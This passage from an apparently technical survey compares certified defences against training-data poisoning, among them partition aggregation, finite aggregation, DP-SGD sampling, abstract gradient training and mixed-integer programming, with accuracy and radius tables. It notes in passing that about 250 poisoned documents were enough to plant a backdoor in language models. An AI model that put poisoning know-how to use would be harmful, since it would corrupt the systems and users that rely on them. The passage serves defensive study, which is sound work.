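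Wang and colleagues prove matching limits for two simple tasks. In one, the learner already knows how inputs group into classes and only has to find each group's label. In the other, the learner must memorise an unrelated label for every input. For classes that follow bell curves, they prove only that n is at least a certain size, which leaves a gap when the classes overlap heavily. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) lists only the two simple tasks as rigorously proved. It adds that the conjecture may overestimate untargeted attacks, since one set of poisoned examples may be unable to damage many different predictions at once.

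No general proof or published refutation seems to have appeared since, but a short calculation suggests that the conjecture fails when labels are noisy. Suppose 51% of the examples of some input are labeled A and 49% are labeled B. A majority vote needs about 4,100 clean examples to pick A with 90% probability, and no method that treats the two labels alike needs fewer. With a million examples, the conjectured limit is therefore about 240 additions or removals. But A leads by about 20,000 examples, so it keeps its majority after nearly 20,000 additions or removals, about 80 times the limit. The conjecture allows for a constant factor, but this ratio grows without bound as the split approaches 50:50.

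The conjecture remains plausible for tasks with clean labels, where the error proportional to dη suggests a similar limit. A learner that needs fewer examples should also allow a stronger defence on these tasks.

### Losses that better methods could remove

Some of the accuracy that private training used to lose was avoidable. De, Berrada and colleagues raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by nearly ten percentage points without weakening the privacy guarantee. Similarly, in statistics, earlier efficient methods that were both private and robust needed about d^3.5 records to learn a d-dimensional bell curve. Hopkins and colleagues reduced this to about d², which is nearly the minimum.

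Other losses may be unavoidable only because computing is limited. One example occurs when estimating a long list of d averages, all but k of which are zero. With unlimited computing, about k · log d records are enough, even if the method must be private and robust. Georgiev and Hopkins show that, if a widely used conjecture about hard computational problems is true, efficient private methods with very small failure probabilities need many more records, up to about k².

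Most of the accuracy loss on ordinary benchmarks has not been proved unavoidable. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so the removal argument doesn't rule out certifying 26 changes on a typical image. Feldman's theorem could explain several points of lost accuracy, but only if CIFAR-10 contains enough rare kinds of image whose labels can't be predicted from the rest of the data. No theorem requires a certificate to come from a private model, either. In the okapi example, though, the defender has only 20 photographs, so no improvement in training will make it possible to certify 20 changes. The defender needs more photographs or a trusted source outside the training data.

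## Certificates that need no random sampling of models

A certificate needs a limit on how much a few changed training examples can affect a prediction. Random noise is one way to get that limit, and another is to use each example to train only one of several models that vote on the prediction. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training data into N parts, train one ordinary model on each, and predict the class with the most votes. Adding or removing an example changes one model and therefore at most one vote. The defender trains all N models and counts all their votes, so there is no probability to estimate.

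### How partition aggregation works

A hash function assigns each example to a part. Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values of an image, divide the sum by N, and use the remainder as the number of the part. Other rules work too, as long as they depend only on the example. If the defender put the first 500 images in one part, the next 500 in another and so on, an attacker could change all the models by inserting one image at the front, which would push an image across every boundary.

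Training also has to be deterministic, so that a part with the same contents always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the images in each part and fix the random seed.

Suppose class A wins with n_A votes, and another class c gets n_c. The certified radius is the largest whole number R for which

2R ≤ n_A − n_c − t_c for every other class c,

where t_c is 1 if a tie between A and c would go to c, and 0 otherwise. The 2 is there because one changed example can take a vote from A and give it to c.

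For example, suppose 60 of 100 models classify an image as a 5, 24 classify it as a 3, and the rest are split among other digits. After 17 changes, the 5 still wins by at least 43 votes to 41. An eighteenth could produce a tie at 42, and Levine and Feizi's rule gives ties to the lower class number, here the 3, so the radius is 17. Altering an image counts as two changes, because its new contents may put it in a different part.

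The radius can't exceed N/2, so 100 unanimous models certify about 50 changes. In the running example, 100 unanimous sampled models certify only 31, because the defender has to allow for an unlucky sample. Partition certificates also hold for all images at once, including images someone picked after seeing the votes.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* shows how this fits the theory of private training. Suppose the defender picks one of the N parts at random and trains on it. If R examples have changed, the chance of picking an affected part is at most R/N, so the procedure is private with ε = 0 and δ = R/N. With 100 parts, one example can shift a class probability by 1 percentage point, compared with 1.9 for DP-SGD in the running example. This is a poor privacy guarantee, since the chosen model may have memorised everything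 in its part, but it is enough for a certificate. The paper's theorem counts a substitution as one change, but with a hash of the example's contents, it must count as two here too.

### Learning from a fraction of the data

The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model trains on only about 1/N of the examples. The table gives results from Levine and Feizi, who trained their networks from scratch. The median radius is the attack size at which certified accuracy falls to 50%. The total time is the number of parts multiplied by the reported time per part on one GPU.

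| Data | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius | Total training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
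| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none | 5.0 hours |

The method works well on digits. Each of the 3,000 models learned from only about 20 images and got half its answers wrong, but the errors were scattered enough for the vote to be right 93% of the time. Half the test images have a radius of 509 or more, about twice the 250 poisoned documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in language models. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of parts from 50 to 250 raises the largest possible radius from 25 to 125 but lowers the median radius from 9 to 5, because each model becomes too weak.

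Accuracy falls more on harder tasks. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) used 1.28 million small ImageNet pictures in 1,000 classes. A single network classified 52.5% of test images correctly. Splitting the data into three parts reduced this to 35.9%, and splitting it into 16 reduced it to 18.3% and gave a radius of at most 8. When the true class only had to be among the top 100 guesses, splitting the data into 16 parts reduced accuracy from 97.0% to 83.2%, a much smaller proportional loss.

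Wang and Feizi suggest a quick way to choose the number of parts. The defender trains one model on, say, a fiftieth of the data. If that model is accurate enough, 50 parts should be fine, since the vote is rarely less accurate than the individual models. The reasoning behind the lethal dose conjecture is similar.

They also divided the width of each layer by √N, where N is the number of parts. The computation in a layer grows with the square of its width, so this keeps the total across the models roughly constant. Training all 16 networks took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 for the single large one. Classifying the 50,000 test images took 78 seconds instead of 14, because these networks were already too narrow to get the full saving.

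Most of the accuracy lost on CIFAR-10 comes from learning visual features from so few images. In a variant of their method, Levine and Feizi first learned features from all the images without their labels, then trained each model on the labels in its own part. With 1,000 parts, accuracy rose from 44.5% to 89.0%, and the median radius was 392 changed labels. This certificate doesn't cover changes to the images, since every model depends on all of them. Learning the features from a trusted public collection instead would avoid that limitation, so pretraining helps here for much the same reason as in private training.

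### Getting more from the same vote

The basic certificate assumes that every changed example flips a vote for the winner. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) make a less pessimistic calculation in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*. They split the data into N·d small parts and give each part to d of N·d models. Each model still sees about 1/N of the data, so accuracy hardly changes, but every example reaches d models whose votes the defender can inspect.

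If a and b are the shares of those d models that vote for the winner and the runner-up, changing the example can reduce the winner's lead by at most

(1 + a − b)/N,

as a fraction of all votes. When all d models vote for the winner, this is 2/N, the same as in partition aggregation. When they are evenly split between the two classes, it is 1/N. The certificate adds up the worst R of these reductions and compares the total with the lead.

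On CIFAR-10 with N = 50 and d = 32, certified accuracy rises from 46.4% to 50.3% against 10 changes and from 19.4% to 19.9% against 20. To get this gain, the defender trains 1,600 models instead of 50, which is 32 times as much training.

Run-off election, a 2023 method, needs no extra models. Each model first votes for the class it scores highest, and the two classes with the most votes go to a second round. Every model then votes for the one it scores higher, so models that first voted for an eliminated class still contribute to the margin. Wang and Feizi note that this improves the certified bounds of both partition aggregation and finite aggregation.

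Bagging, by contrast, trains each model on an independent random subset, so an example can appear in several subsets or none, and the defender has to estimate the vote with confidence bounds. Wang and colleagues compare published results on CIFAR-10. Partition aggregation certified more than 46% of images against 10 added examples and about 34% against 20. Methods based on random subsets certified less than 40% against 10 and less than 25% against 20, with a 0.1% chance of error, although they allowed for a somewhat more general attacker.

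### A thousand times less training

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* uses the same pretrained ResNet18 for partition aggregation and DP-SGD, so their training work can be compared. Each partition model trains for at most 400 passes over its own part and stops early if its training accuracy hasn't improved for 100 passes. Since every image belongs to one part, 100 models together process each image at most 400 times, about as many times as a single DP-SGD model does.

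The full set of 100 partition models takes roughly the same work as one private model, and 1,000 sampled private models take about 1,000 times as much. This is an estimate from the two sets of settings, not a published measurement, and it leaves out the extra work of clipping. At the rate assumed earlier for an A100, the partition models take 2.8 GPU-hours, compared with 2,800 for the private models. Using 200 parts instead of 100 would hardly change the total. Prediction takes 100 forward passes with the 100 partition models, compared with 1,000 for the private models.

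The paper plots certified accuracy for both methods on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, but its text doesn't state which one certifies more. It claims an improvement only over the earlier Rényi analysis of DP-SGD. The formulas show what the result depends on. The table below gives the approximate radius in a two-class problem on CIFAR-10 when both methods give the winner the same share of the vote. These radii assume that the class probabilities for DP-SGD are known and that the winner also wins ties.

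| Share of votes for the winner | 100 parts | DP-SGD, 8 passes | DP-SGD, 15 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 75% | 25 | 14 | 10 |
| 90% | 40 | 26 | 19 |
| 99% | 49 | 48 | 35 |

For the same share of votes, partition aggregation certifies more in every row. But the shares will usually differ, because a partition model learns from 500 images and a private model learns from 50,000, though with noise. To certify as much as partition models do with a 75% vote, private models would have to agree about 88% of the time. They may well agree that often on a task where 500 images are too few to learn from. On easy data, partition models probably agree almost as often as private ones, which leaves little reason to train privately.

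Training for more passes shrinks the certified radius of private models but not that of partition models. The comparison also depends on the size of the attack, because a partition into 100 parts certifies nothing beyond 50 changes. On digits, the paper also uses 150 and 200 parts, which raise the limit to 75 and 100 changes. A thousand private models trained on the digits for eight passes could certify at most about 56.

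### Voting on actions in a game

COPA (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) applies partition aggregation to policies trained on recorded play. It divides the episodes into disjoint parts, trains a policy on each, and has the policies vote on each action. The vote gap gives a radius for each action, as it does for an image.

Certifying the total reward is much harder, because one changed action leads to a different position in the game, where the policies vote again. COPA therefore searches a tree of positions. In each position, it works out which actions the attacker could force with the allowed number of poisoned episodes, and it follows each of them. It certifies the lowest total reward it finds. If the attacker can force either of two actions at each of 30 steps, there are about a billion paths. The search also needs a finite list of actions and a game in which the same action in the same position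 always has the same result.

Liu and colleagues used a bound on a score for their private policies. The bound doesn't require a tree, and it also covers games with chance events.

### Bounding every model that training could reach

A single, almost ordinary training run can also be certified. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) introduced abstract gradient training, which keeps a range for every weight. The range contains every value the weight could have reached under any allowed poisoning.

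The ranges start with zero width because the attacker can't change the initial weights. Suppose a batch has 1,000 examples, the learning rate is 0.1, and clipping keeps each entry of a gradient between −1 and 1. Replacing one example can then change an entry of the average gradient by at most 0.002. If the attacker replaces five, a weight can end up at most 0.001 higher or lower after the first step. From the second step on, the gradients of the clean examples are also uncertain, because they depend on weights now known only as ranges. The method computes bounds on those gradients, adds the worst-case effect of five new replacements, and widens the ranges to match.

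After training, the defender runs a test image through the network using each weight's range instead of a single value. If the lowest possible score for one class is above the highest for every other class, no allowed attack can change the prediction. Clipping is necessary only if the attacker can insert arbitrary examples. If the attacker can only alter examples slightly, the training procedure needs no change.

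Arithmetic on ranges takes at most four times as much work as ordinary arithmetic, and Sosnin and colleagues report that training usually takes less than twice as long. Computing tighter ranges takes more work, especially in deep and wide networks. The defender deploys one model, so each prediction needs one forward pass, plus a pass with ranges if someone wants a certificate.

In one test, they fine-tuned the last layer of a small network that separates normal retinal scans from abnormal ones. Each batch held 6,000 scans, half of them showing a condition missing from the earlier training. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the model's accuracy before fine-tuning until about 600 scans per batch could have wrong labels. If the attacker could instead alter the images by up to 0.02 per pixel, about 500 altered scans per batch were enough to remove the guaranteed improvement.

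The certificate covers an attacker who stays within these budgets in every batch, but only for one random seed and one order of the data. In the 2025 version of the method, Sosnin and colleagues assume that poisoning doesn't change the order of the examples. An inserted example that shifted every later one would break this assumption. In partition aggregation, it would affect only one model, and the certificate already allows for the loss of that model's vote.

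The bounds become too loose in ordinary deep learning because the method treats every weight separately. It allows the attacker a different worst-case set of examples for each weight, although a real attacker has to choose one set for all of them. This looseness grows with each training step, and bounds of this type tend to weaken exponentially with the depth of the network. The bounds are also looser for classification into many classes than for two-class problems or regression. Useful guarantees therefore often require larger batches and fewer passes over the data than usual.

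On handwritten digits with flipped labels, the 2024 paper finds no setting in which abstract gradient training does better than the 3,000-model version of partition aggregation. However, abstract gradient training needs only one model.

The 2025 paper describes tighter alternatives to separate ranges. These track how weights depend on one another but require solving optimisation problems at every step. The paper also suggests combining the method with partition aggregation, which could in principle make the radius much larger. If bounds on the individual models proved that each vote could survive two changes in its part, an attacker would need three changes to flip each vote, and the radius of 17 in the earlier example would become 53.

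### Finding the worst attack exactly

Partition aggregation and abstract gradient training can both fail to certify a prediction that is safe. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) removes this uncertainty by writing the attack, the whole training run and the final test as one optimisation problem. A yes-or-no variable for each example records whether the attacker changes it, and the number of changes can't exceed the attacker's budget. Further constraints describe every forward pass, gradient and weight update. The solver then looks for the poisoned dataset that does the most damage.

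If the solver finishes, it gives an exact answer: the worst attack within the budget and a proof that no other is worse. As with abstract gradient training, this holds for a fixed starting point and order of the data.

The difficulty is the size of the problem. Each hidden unit with the common ReLU activation needs a yes-or-no variable for every example at every step, to record whether the unit is active. A network with 50 hidden units that trains for 100 steps on batches of 100 examples needs 500,000 such variables. A linear model has no hidden units and needs only about 10,000 for its training loss, plus one for each training example. The weights are unknown too, so the constraints contain products of unknowns, and solving such problems can take time that grows exponentially with their size. Sosnin and colleagues report exact certification for small, linear models. At that scale, the method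 can show how loose the faster certificates are, but it can't replace them.

### Prices compared

The first two rows of the table use the settings of the running example on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Training work | Work per prediction | Main loss of accuracy | Certified changes | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, 1,000 sampled models | 1,000 private runs | 1,000 passes | Clipping and noise | At most 51 | Holds except with a small chance α |
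| Partition aggregation, 100 parts | About one private run | 100 passes | Each model sees 1% of the data | At most 50 | Certain |
| Finite aggregation, 100 parts, d = 32 | About 32 private runs | 3,200 passes | Same as partition aggregation | At most 50, but higher for many images | Certain |
| Abstract gradient training | Usually under 2 ordinary runs | 1 pass, plus 1 with ranges for a certificate | Large batches, few passes, sometimes clipping | Very few in deep networks with many classes | Certain for one seed and data order |
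| Mixed-integer programming | One very large optimisation problem | 1 pass | None | The exact maximum | Certain for one seed and data order, small linear models only |

Partition aggregation is the natural first choice for a defender who only wants to classify images safely. It takes far less computation than sampled private models, and its certificates can't fail by chance. Sampled private models are still worth considering in some cases.

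One case is when the people in the data need privacy anyway. A hospital that has to train with DP-SGD has already accepted the loss of accuracy, so the certificate only adds the extra models and the privacy they use up. With partition aggregation, the hospital would need PATE's noisy votes to protect the patients, and could then answer only a limited number of questions.

Private models also suit tasks whose outputs are continuous, such as the force to apply to a robot's joint. A hundred policies will each give a slightly different force, so there is no majority. The defender could use the median, which a few changed policies can't move far if the rest are close together, but the median doesn't bound the reward over a whole episode. The private bound on a score does, and Liu and colleagues used it for the simulated runner Half Cheetah.

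In a third case, the attacker tampers with both the training data and the test image. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* certifies both methods against this by adding noise to the image before each vote. Suppose again that 90% of the votes, now cast on noisy images, go to one of two classes. By the paper's formulas, if the attacker can shift the image by half a standard deviation of the noise, the radius falls from 40 changes to 30 for partition aggregation with 100 parts, and from 26 to 24 for DP-SGD. If the attacker can shift it by a full standard deviation, the radius is 13 for partition aggregation and 16 for DP-SGD.
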